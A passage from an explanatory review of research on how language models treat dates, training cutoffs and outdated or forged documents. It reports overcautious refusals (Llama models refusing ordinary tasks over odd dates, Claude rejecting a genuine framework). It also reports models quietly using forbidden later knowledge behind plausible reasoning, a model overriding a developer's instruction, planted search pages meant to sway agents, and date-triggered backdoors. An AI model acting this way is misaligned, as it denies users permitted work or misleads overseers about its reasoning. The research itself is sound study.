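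They also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. After a model picked one, the researchers dated it 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. The table shows the results, with ranges where they differed between the two sets of queries.

| Model | Average move, in places | Top ten became newer by | Choices reversed in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0–5.3 | 3.9–4.8 years | 25% |
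| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6–3.8 | 3.0–3.2 years | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5–3.7 | 2.0–2.8 years | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4–2.6 | 2.2–2.8 years | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1–2.3 | 1.3–1.9 years | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9–2.3 | 0.8–1.5 years | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8–2.0 | 1.3–1.4 years | not tested |

Some passages moved far, one of them by 95 places, but the average change was small. Reversing the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, but the largest measured shift was 4.8 years.

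Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models have a recency bias, a preference for whatever looks newer. The ranking test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The dated list started with the oldest passages on top, so any change in which passages made the top ten brought in newer ones. A model that ignored the dates and shuffled the list a little on the second pass would also have scored above zero. The paper reports no second pass without dates, which would have shown how much shuffling to expect.

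The test with pairs has a similar gap. Adding any date can change a close decision, and the researchers never gave the newer date to the passage the model already preferred. Recency bias probably caused some of the reversals, but we can't tell how many. All seven models are also from 2023 and 2024, and within each family the dates affected the larger models less.

### What happens when only the collection date changes?

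In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment. They gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each labelled with its revision date and a collection date, and asked a question about a particular day. Between runs, they swapped only the two collection dates.

One of their questions asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025:

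| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Team on the page | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date before the swap | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date after the swap | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The answer is the Boston Bruins both times. The newer version was already eight days old on the day in question, and it doesn't matter which version the software fetched first.

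The swap lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points on 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51% to 4%. The models gave the older version's answer instead of becoming vague or declining to answer. That answer became more common by about as much as the correct one became rarer.

The models seem to choose the document whose label is closest to the date in the question, whatever the label means. The effect remained when the other collection date was a day earlier instead of a day later, so they weren't just choosing the page collected first. A tool could produce labels like these by fetching an outdated mirror of the page today and reusing a copy of the current page that it stored yesterday. The effect also remained when the question's date was in words and the labels' dates were in numbers. But when both collection dates were months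 after the date in the question, swapping them changed accuracy by less than 3 points. On invented records, which the models can't have seen in training, the loss was more than 90 points.

Explaining the labels didn't help. The original prompt already defined the collection date as the time when software fetched the page, which could be after the revision. Oh and colleagues tried two other explanations, a different name for the label and a different position. They also told the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions. With that instruction, the loss was still 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages, compared with 38 to 53 for the original prompt.

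The swap is an extreme case, because the label that exactly matches the question is on the wrong page. A search tool that fetches both pages today would give them the same collection date. If the user asks about today, that date matches the question for both pages, so it doesn't help a model choose between them. The five models still lost between 1 and 13 points with such labels, compared with a prompt that listed the collection dates as unknown. That is a much smaller loss than in the swap.

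Reasoning before answering reduced the problem in some models. In Qwen3.5-35B, it cut the loss from 30 points to 11. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano still lost 52 points when it reasoned. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most about 2 points on the Wikipedia pages, too little to distinguish from chance. They can't have been relying mainly on memory, because without the pages they answered at most 22% and 8% of the questions correctly, respectively.

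On the invented records, both models were right every time at high reasoning effort. At low effort, Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't match the expected wording. All but one of its 256 answers after the swap included the newer fact, though 21 of them also mentioned the older one. The best models of late 2026 therefore seem to understand what a collection date is. But many products use smaller open models, and the same label can determine which answer they give.

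### Can an old document override a correct answer?

A correctly dated document can also mislead a model that doesn't allow for the document's age. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance was reversed, drawn from medicine, law, software and online platform rules. In 2024, for instance, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to government agencies. A 2010 legal guide that describes the doctrine was correct when it was published but is now out of date.

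The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and counted how often the model's answer stopped being correct, which they call poisoning. In medicine, they also varied the label above the document and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document over its own knowledge:

| Label on the outdated document | Told to follow it? | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
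|---|---|---|---|
| "Retrieved documentation", with its year | no | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current retrieved documentation", with its year | no | 34% | 61% |
| "Retrieved documentation", with its year | yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current retrieved documentation", with its year | yes | 66% | 76% |

The first row best measures the models' own judgment, because a model that follows a document when told to is only obeying an instruction. In that row, a single old document overturned about a third of the correct answers. The rate was similar for Qwen in the other three fields, and about half as high for Llama.

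The second row is a cleaner test of recency bias than the ranking experiment because only the label differs. Calling the document "most current" raised Qwen's error rate by 24 points. Llama's rose by 4, which could be due to chance. A false claim to be up to date can therefore affect models of the same size very differently.

Outdated documents can mislead newer models too. Given a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right on its own. This test probably included the instruction to follow the document, so it measures how far the model will defer when told to, not how often it would go wrong without that instruction. GPT-5.5 was misled much less often about law (12 of 46 answers) and about software and platform rules (4 of 33).

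Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could use the dates they were given. For 50 of the reversals, they showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one from before the guidance changed and one from after. A model that tracked the change would switch from the old answer to the new one. Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47.

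This is partly because a document's age doesn't show whether its advice still holds. Plenty of guidance from 2010 is still in force. To switch correctly based on dates alone, a model has to recall roughly when the guidance changed. The experiment shows that giving the end of the validity period would help most, but documents almost never include that date.

A model can also be misled by a document that it would label as outdated. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B in a separate prompt whether each old medical recommendation was still current, it labelled all 87 as superseded, though it gave 39 of the 87 current ones the same label. But on the 53 questions that it could answer unaided, it got 35 wrong when the prompt told it to follow the outdated document.

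### Should a model prefer the newest document?

The obvious remedy for stale documents is to rank newer ones higher. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one up-to-date and two outdated documents for each case, and scored the search results with this rule:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how well the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement is 1 if the document contains wording about one document superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

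In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, the rule lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were correct, but 53% to 61% of answers were still wrong. When the dates were removed, changes in the poisoning rate ranged from a 4-point drop to a 1-point rise, and none was statistically significant.

With wrong dates, the rule failed completely. It never selected the up-to-date document in any of the four fields, which was worse than a search that ignored dates. The formula explains why. Suppose the up-to-date document has a similarity of 0.80 and an outdated one 0.75, and that they have the newest and oldest years in the collection. With correct dates, the rule works well:

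up-to-date: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90

outdated: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375

If someone swaps the dates, the scores become 0.40 and 0.875. The up-to-date document's similarity would then have to be higher by a whole point to make up for the wrong date, which rarely happens when both documents cover the same subject.

A rule that prefers newer documents therefore protects against staleness but rewards anyone who fakes a date. How well it works depends on the question. Suppose one current page and two stale ones disagree about who the minister is. Picking a page at random gives the right name a third of the time. Picking the newest gives the right name unless somebody has faked a newer date, so it is better as long as that happens in fewer than two-thirds of searches. But suppose nine old pages correctly name the author of a famous novel, and a tenth, with today's date, names somebody else.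 Picking at random is right 90% of the time, while picking the newest is always wrong.

A developer could apply the rule only to facts that change. This would protect answers about the novelist but not about the minister, and forgers have more reason to lie about ministers. The share of fakes also won't stay fixed, because once people know that a search tool favours new pages, the easiest way to get a page read is to put today's date on it.

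Discarding pages without a trustworthy date is safer in theory, but it can remove a lot of evidence. Lu and Setiawan kept only evidence they could show was no later than the claim it concerned. This left 54% of the 2,513 claims they analyzed with no evidence, more because of missing or inconclusive dates than because the evidence was too late.

### What could confirm a date?

A copy in a web archive proves that the page existed when the archive saved it. If a page claims to be from November 2026 and an archive holds the same text from 2019, the new date is false. A first copy from 2026 is much weaker evidence that a page is new, because archives often find pages late and the page may be years older. An archive also can't show that a story posted yesterday is false, since genuine news from yesterday has no older copy either. None of these experiments gave a model access to an archive, so it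 isn't clear whether models would check one unprompted.

A document's text often contains clues to its age. In the hockey example, the newer page lists the Columbus Blue Jackets among Harris's former teams, so a reader could tell which page came later even without dates. The five open models often chose the older version on pages like these, even though they were also given the revision dates. The losses were larger on the invented records, which had no such clues, so the clues may have helped a little, but the researchers didn't test this.

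Stronger models can work out from two texts that one has replaced the other. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, whose publisher keeps an official list of replacements. They took the summaries of a replaced standard and its replacement, and removed every sentence that mentioned the replacement. They then showed a model these summaries, the title and date of each standard, and an answer that relied on the replaced one. The model had to notice that the cited standard was no longer in force. In another condition, they added a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the cited standard as in force.

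| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught when the register said "in force" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could read the evidence almost perfectly, but one wrong line was enough to make it stop doing so. The models also caught fewer replaced standards when the line stated only that the register recorded no replacement, which was true. When the researchers described the line as an unverified note, the models other than Gemma recovered most of the lost catches, but they also went back to raising more false alarms about standards that a later standard had amended but not replaced.

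Shah and colleagues suspect that the models relied partly on similarities between the summaries, because a replacement usually repeats much of the older standard's summary. The dates in the test were all genuine, and the models presumably used them to tell which standard came later. Swapping the two dates might therefore have led the models to reject the current standard. A test of whether models can detect a false date would have to include texts that contradict it.

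Models respond most clearly to agreement between sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted pages promoting a product or service in the search results of 13 models. The models recommended it more often as the number of different sources in favour grew, but not when the same source appeared several times. That is a sensible way to treat evidence if the sources are independent, but in this study the researchers had written them all.

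A single page that imitated an authority persuaded Gemini 3 Flash in 27% of cases, while three agreeing pages, made to look like an institution, a news site and a forum, persuaded it in 73%. The same three pages persuaded GPT-5.4 mini in 2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The study didn't involve false dates, but a forger could use the same method to support a false date.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted page in the main test. But in a smaller test about software add-ons for AI agents, its caution led it to reject OpenClaw, a genuine framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had tampered with the search results.

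## What happens when the stated current date or cutoff is wrong?

A model usually gets today's date from its prompt, where software inserts it. If that date is wrong, the model can misjudge a correctly dated document. For example, if the prompt gave the date as 6 December 2025, the model in the running example would place the minister's resignation almost a year in the future. A prompt can also give the wrong training cutoff. Some of these errors are accidents, but researchers also give models false dates on purpose.

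### Does the date change answers that don't depend on it?

Many open models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and these templates often insert today's date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the prompts of six open models. The models answered 96 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering exam questions, school mathematics, programming, and instructions with checkable rules such as using no commas. None of the correct answers depended on the date. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers.

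The researchers compared nine dates from 2024 to 2026. Switching between two of them changed whether a typical model was right on 6.6% of a benchmark's questions, or about 6 of 96. The benchmark score moved by only about 2 percentage points, because some answers became right as others became wrong. For example, Llama 3.2 3B had to solve x² + 1 = 0 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. It found the solution, x = 1, when the date was 12 February 2025. When the date was 10 February, it calculated 1² + 1 = 2 but concluded that there was no solution.

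The table shows the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, averaged over the four benchmarks. For comparison, the last column shows the share that switched when the date stayed the same and only the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) changed.

| Model | Two dates from 2024–2026 | Two consecutive days | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
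| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

Batch size has no meaning for the model, so most of these switches probably don't come from reasoning about the date. When a model is nearly undecided between two answers, any small change can switch its answer. Only the Llama models switched clearly more answers between distant dates than between consecutive days. Zahran and colleagues don't claim that the date matters more than other parts of the prompt, which they mostly didn't vary.

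The effect still makes results harder to reproduce. None of the 11 evaluation tools the researchers examined fixes the date by default, and none of 16 published papers that used such models reported the date. The date also affected some safety results, including which known jailbreaks still worked.

### Why did some dates make Llama models refuse?

To find the worst case, the researchers searched about 3.7 million dates from the year 0 to 9999, including impossible ones such as 31 February. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5 points lower on the exam questions when the date was set to 17 January 3846, and 28.1 points lower in mathematics when it was set to 1 May 1342. Llama 3.2 3B lost about 20 points on two benchmarks when the date was set to days in 1941 and 1963. None of the other four models had a statistically significant loss.

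Most of the lost answers were refusals. One cited a model cutoff of December 2023 and a current year of 3846. In another case, Llama 3.2 3B was told to discuss a quotation without using commas. It used commas in an opening objection that 1 July 1963 could not be a valid date because computers did not exist yet.

The year was not the only cause of this apparent date disbelief. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on the exam questions when the stated date was 14 July 3846 than when it was the ordinary date. When the researchers read 25 of the smaller model's refusals, only 6 mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Most were generic, like "I can't help with that."

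The stated cutoff also mattered. Both Llama templates put the December 2023 cutoff directly above the date, so a date in 1941 implies that the model is running before its training ended. The researchers changed that line for the smaller model:

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Loss on exam questions (date in 1941) | Loss on instructions (date in 1963) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
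| Moved to 1900 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removed the contradiction and most of the loss. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also reduced the loss, even though it still contradicts a date in 1941, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

Errors this large are unlikely to happen by accident. The dates 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a misconfigured clock might supply, had no more effect than random dates. None of the dates tested from 2024 to 2026 caused a significant loss of accuracy. A clock that is a year behind is therefore unlikely to make a model much worse at arithmetic. It could still make the model reject recent news, but these benchmarks don't test that.

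### Wrong cutoffs in hidden prompts

Developers who use a commercial model may not see everything in its prompt. Willison (2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*) asked GPT-5 for the date without supplying one and got the correct answer. Adding his own system prompt didn't remove the hidden date. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, includes what appears to be the hidden text. It gives the cutoff as October 2024, although OpenAI lists 30 September. The hidden text could be why GPT-5 answered October when Qian and colleagues asked for its cutoff.

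Users have since reported a much larger error. *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post by dmarkin on the same forum, reports that GPT-5.4 cited its system prompt for a June 2024 cutoff and would not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives the actual cutoff as 31 August 2025. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 without web search, which suggests that the model had information from after the cutoff in its prompt. Someone replied to confirm the behaviour and promised to raise it with "the team".

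In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user reported getting the same June 2024 date from GPT-5.5, whose official cutoff is 1 December 2025, and suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. Without search, the model gave GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it could name. Another user asked for dated news of the war in Ukraine and got nothing from after June 2024.

An older model would answer like this, but so might a newer one that follows a wrong stated cutoff, just as GPT-4o seemed to follow its official one. A better test would ask for a fact from 2025 that is hard to guess. A correct answer would show that the model has later knowledge, but a failure would be inconclusive.

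Someone signing as Mark G., apparently from OpenAI, replied that the company's internal team had been asked about the discrepancy. He suggested that the model's statement might be outdated, that the request might have been routed to another model, or that the documentation might be wrong. Neither thread establishes the cause. One guess is that OpenAI reused an old line, since the template of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, also gives June 2024 as the cutoff.

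In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on the company's behalf explains that OpenAI added a cutoff to the prompt of GPT-4o mini, an earlier and cheaper model, because without one the model could not identify its own cutoff and made more mistakes about events from the previous year. But a stated cutoff that is too early can make a model leave out information it learned in training, and it also makes the model's estimate of the current date too early.

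### When a prompt contains two dates

A hidden date can also conflict with one the developer provides. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer who wanted to test a scheduling program with a fixed date told four models on 12 February 2026 to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave 6 February as the date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with the explanation that the system message took priority over the developer's instruction.

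GPT-5 mini was right about the real date, but it treated a request to pretend as a conflicting factual claim. A model can identify today as the 12th and still plan a meeting as if it were the 6th. If it keeps using the real date instead, the developer can't repeat the same test on a later day.

*Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* describes a test in which a model received two correct dates from different time zones. At about 10:40 p.m. on 13 August 2026 in Bogotá, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly repeated the local date from the developer's prompt. When the developer attached OpenAI's web search tool, the model answered 14 August without running a search. The tool had added the date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of Bogotá.

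The developer stated the time zone, marked the local date as authoritative and repeated that date after the question, but the model still answered 14 August. For users in Bogotá, the same error would occur from seven in the evening until midnight every day. The developer had also seen the model put the wrong date in reminders, which can make someone miss an appointment. An error of one day hardly matters when judging an old article.

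### Why do economists give models false dates?

Economists often test a forecasting method on the past by giving it only the data available in, for example, May 2005 and comparing its forecast with what happened by May 2006. A language model was probably trained on text about 2006, so it may repeat the outcome from that text instead of forecasting it, an error called lookahead bias. Many researchers try to prevent this by telling the model that today is May 2005 and that it must not use later information.

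In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models obey an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date. They had three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, listed that month's economic figures and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt kept the figures and the limit but changed the date to 15 February 2030. A model that obeyed the limit should make about the same forecasts in both cases, because it would have no other information about either 2005 or 2030.

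The test covered 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed the test for all three variables. The differences were especially clear around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, the models usually identified the start of a recession when the prompt gave the true date, and made lower forecasts than when it gave 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified the lower forecasts with sensible economic arguments that mentioned nothing after the permitted date. Only the comparison with 2030 showed that it was probably using later knowledge.

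A model might also treat 2005 and 2030 differently for some other reason. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the stated date up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less, with some exceptions, including growth forecasts from Qwen3 that varied with the season. The date itself therefore probably explains a small part of the original differences.

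In a second test, the limit was the same as the stated date. Qwen3, told that it was August 2008, referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. That fall had only just begun in August, so the model had used information from after the stated date.

### Can a model set aside what it learned later?

Models do much better when the question asks directly about the information they are supposed to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) prompted three models with earlier cutoffs and counted how often their answers changed as required. They succeeded on about 82.5% of questions about facts, such as who was president in a given year, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer indirectly. The question about the Tokyo Olympics is of the second kind, because the model has to ignore the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention.

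Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 13% to 20% for the two ordinary models in the same comparison. But *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* found that asking an ordinary model to think step by step could make it worse. On a stricter version of the indirect questions, this prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 25%. The rate was 65% when the model first restated its pretended cutoff in one short sentence. Long reasoning may bring up the events the model is supposed to ignore.

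Changing the answer is also a weak test, because a model can change some answers and still forecast better than it could without later knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pretended and real ignorance using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Telling models to ignore later information left a 52% performance gap between the two. Later knowledge influenced the forecasts even when the written reasoning didn't mention it, and models optimised for reasoning were worse at pretending not to know.

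Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, tested newer commercial models. They asked for the outcome of an event when the models were supposed to answer as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. They also asked for encyclopedia-style descriptions as of an earlier date and counted the claims that used later information.

| Model | Correct outcome, 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Later information in descriptions |
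|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 42% | 41% | 16% |

Ding and colleagues count every correct outcome as a leak of later knowledge. They attribute the high one-day figures to models' difficulty with exact time boundaries. But outcomes are often easier to predict the day before, so some of these answers may be legitimate forecasts. Forecasting is a weaker explanation for Gemini's results, since it was right almost as often from a month away.

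The wording and position of the instruction also affected how often later information leaked into answers. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. The second instruction only gives a date, so the model has to infer that it should ignore later events, although the researchers treat the two as equivalent.

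They then trained a small Qwen model to judge whether other answers used information from after a stated cutoff. After this training, the model itself correctly answered under 1% of questions about outcomes after the cutoff, down from 77%, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT. The leak rate in its descriptions fell less, from 22% to 14%. A model that refused every question about outcomes would score zero on the first measure, but this model's descriptions also became somewhat more accurate.

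The surest way to prevent leaks is to keep later text out of training. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using about 100 billion tokens per model. Researchers can also use an ordinary model on events after its real cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how strongly Llama 3.3 70B recalled past outcomes. In the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff, measured recall fell sharply and no longer predicted when the model's forecasts would be accurate.

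### Can training make a date trigger different behaviour?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived safety training, unlike the headline-triggered backdoors that Price and colleagues built later. Zahran and colleagues have since shown that models can respond differently to different dates even when nobody has planted a trigger. A tester who finds that a model's answers change between 2023 and 2024 should therefore also compare two dates within the same year. If just as many answers change there, the change between years is not good evidence of a hidden trigger.

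### How far should a model trust the stated date?

A model should normally accept a stated date that falls after its cutoff. If its training data ends in June, nothing in that data can show that a stated date of 6 December 2026 is wrong. A stated date in 3846 is almost certainly wrong, but the model can still answer questions that don't depend on the date, such as one about anatomy.

A stated date before the cutoff is different, because the model's training data can disprove it. If the date in the prompt is 6 March 2026 but the training data includes election results from May 2026, today can't be 6 March. If the model is told to pretend that it is 6 March, it should do so, but it doesn't have to treat the date as true. If the prompt gives the date as a fact, it is probably a mistake, and the model should assume that today is at least as late as the newest events in its training data, and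 probably some months later.

The hardest case is a date that is plausible but out of date. Suppose the model's prompt gives 15 August 2026, but a search returns an article dated 20 November. With the earlier illustrative figures for forgeries and misprints, only about 0.35% of pages would carry a future date if the stated date were correct. If today were really in December, perhaps 40% of pages would be newer than 15 August. If the model starts with a 2% suspicion that the stated date is out of date, its odds after one such page are:

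(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.40 ÷ 0.0035) ≈ 2.3

That is a probability of about 70% that the stated date is wrong. A second page raises it above 99%. If the date came from a well-maintained clock that is wrong once in 10,000 times, the probability would be about 1% after one page, 57% after two and 99% after three. The model should therefore consider how the date got into the prompt. These figures assume that the pages come from unconnected sources.

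A model can check a stated cutoff in a similar way. If it can clearly recall events from the spring of 2025, a stated cutoff of June 2024 is wrong. A cutoff that is too late is harder to notice, because the model may take its ignorance of a real event as evidence that the event never happened. If the model can't resolve a conflict, it should state the date it is using whenever its answer depends on that date. Someone asking how many days remain before a tax deadline can then correct the date if it is wrong.

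## Which instructions, tools and training methods help?

After a model's release, its developer can still control much of what it reads, though not add the latest news to its training data. The easiest remedy is to put a few lines of instructions in the prompt. Anthropic and Google have both published such instructions, and the two versions lead to different behaviour when a model gets a document it can't check.

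### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses its published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 on its website and in its phone apps. As described earlier, Claude's instructions are to answer as an informed person from June 2026 would if talking to someone from today, and to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check without search. Software fills in today's date, so on 6 December Claude can work out that it has missed about five months of news. According to the prompt, an earlier message that gives a different cutoff may be correct, because users can switch models in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, whose instructions may differ.

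Anthropic has put news about at least one subject directly in the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a notice from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about Anthropic suspending access to two other models on 12 June 2026, to comply with American export controls, and restoring it on 1 July. Claude is to confirm this if asked, and to search for newer information when it can. This works well for subjects the company can foresee, but nobody could write notices for all the news a model might be asked about, such as a minister's resignation.

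The published prompt is also incomplete. When Willison asked Claude about a missing section, Claude replied that Anthropic adds further blocks for features such as web search. The published text therefore doesn't show how Claude is told to handle search results, which matters most for the November article.

Google has suggested telling Gemini 3 Flash that its cutoff is January 2025 and that it should use the current date when it writes search queries. Otherwise, a model that thinks it is still 2025 might add "2025" to its query and get last year's news. But the suggested wording also included "Remember it is 2025 this year", which became false on 1 January 2026 in any product where developers had copied it and not updated it. Anthropic's version avoids this because software inserts the date.

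In its general prompting guide for Gemini 3, Google warns that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts what it learned, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional. Google suggests telling Gemini that the supplied text is the only source of truth. Under the sample wording, the model must not use its own knowledge or common sense, and must treat anything absent from the text as "completely untruthful". Google offers this for material that isn't grounded in the real world, not for news, but a developer whose product keeps calling 2026 articles fictional might still be tempted to use it.

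Anthropic and OpenAI also publish longer documents about how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to judge documents and search results by their reliability. They say Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. The passage has no separate rule for documents newer than the training data, and by the standard set out earlier it doesn't need one. But it contains no warning against treating a recent date as evidence of unreliability.

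The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists outdated information as one reason for a model to express uncertainty, and one of its sample answers begins "As of August 2023". The list doesn't include uncertainty about today's date. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Clearer rules on premises could help, but only if a model can tell a false premise from a true one it hasn't heard about. ChatGPT, for example, treated the premise of Earp's question about Machado's Nobel Prize as false.

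These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully meet it.

### Should a model suspend judgment or trust the document?

Anthropic's instruction has the model suspend judgment on claims until it can check them, while Google's sample wording has it defer to whatever text it receives. The table shows the result of following each policy strictly in the running example, with web search off.

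| What the user supplies | Suspending judgment | Deferring to the text |
|---|---|---|
| The genuine November article | doesn't confirm the resignation | correctly reports the resignation |
| A forged November article | doesn't confirm the resignation | reports a false resignation |
| The August profile | gives the June minister and warns that this may have changed | names the former minister as the current one |

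Suspending judgment never gives the user a false answer here, but it treats the genuine article and the forgery alike. It also doesn't help a user who only wants a summary of the article. The policy works best as a temporary measure, until the model can search. A model with search shouldn't answer "I can't confirm that" when a search would settle the question.

Deferring to documents works well when the developer controls them, as with a company's current staff handbook, but fails with the open web, where anybody can write a page. Google's strict wording would also stop the model from using its memory to notice that a forged article names the wrong party for the minister. And if the real article doesn't name a successor, the model shouldn't conclude that there isn't one.

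The choice between the policies depends on how reliable the document is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the article is right, b the benefit of a correct answer, and h the harm of a wrong one, both compared with giving no answer. Relying on the article is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h ÷ (b + h)

If the article is 95% likely to be right, as assumed in earlier examples, the model should rely on it unless an error would do more than 19 times as much harm as a correct answer would do good. Naming the minister in a chat easily meets this standard. Sending a confidential file to the wrong person might do 100 times as much harm as sending it to the right one would do good, so the model would need to be more than 99% sure. A second report would be enough if, as assumed earlier, one exists for 90% of true stories and 10% of false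 ones. It would multiply the odds that the article is right by nine, from 19:1 to 171:1, or 99.4%.

OpenAI's ranking of possible responses fits this rule. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each response is than the next, which determines whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable.

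In a chat, a model can often avoid the choice by attributing the claim to the newspaper. This doesn't help if the model has to act on the report, or if the page only imitates a newspaper.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Researchers have tested most of the common remedies, but on different models and for different errors. The table gives the strongest result for each remedy and its main weakness.

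| Remedy | Strongest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | after suitable training, OLMo 2 gave the stated year 94.6% of the time | with reasoning off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old Vietnamese province in at least 68% of answers |
| Date in the question | with reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province | two models moved places that hadn't changed province |
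| Web search | raised GPT-4's score on FreshQA by 49 points | GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in over half of its searches |
| Date tool | with reasoning on and orders to use it, GPT-6-Luna's outdated answers fell to 29% | with reasoning off and no such orders, five of six models never used it |
| End of a document's validity period | Qwen2.5-72B handled all 50 reversals of official guidance correctly | documents almost never include it |
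| Replacing training answers about dates | removed date disbelief from Gemini 3 Flash | tested in one model, and not against forged documents |

For a developer who can't retrain the model, the best-supported combination is to put the date in the question and have the model search before it answers. The date helps the model use newer facts it already knows, and the search finds newer facts it lacks. Neither the wording Google suggests nor Anthropic's wording has published test results, so the support for both comes from reasoning and these related experiments.

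### Stating the date and the cutoff

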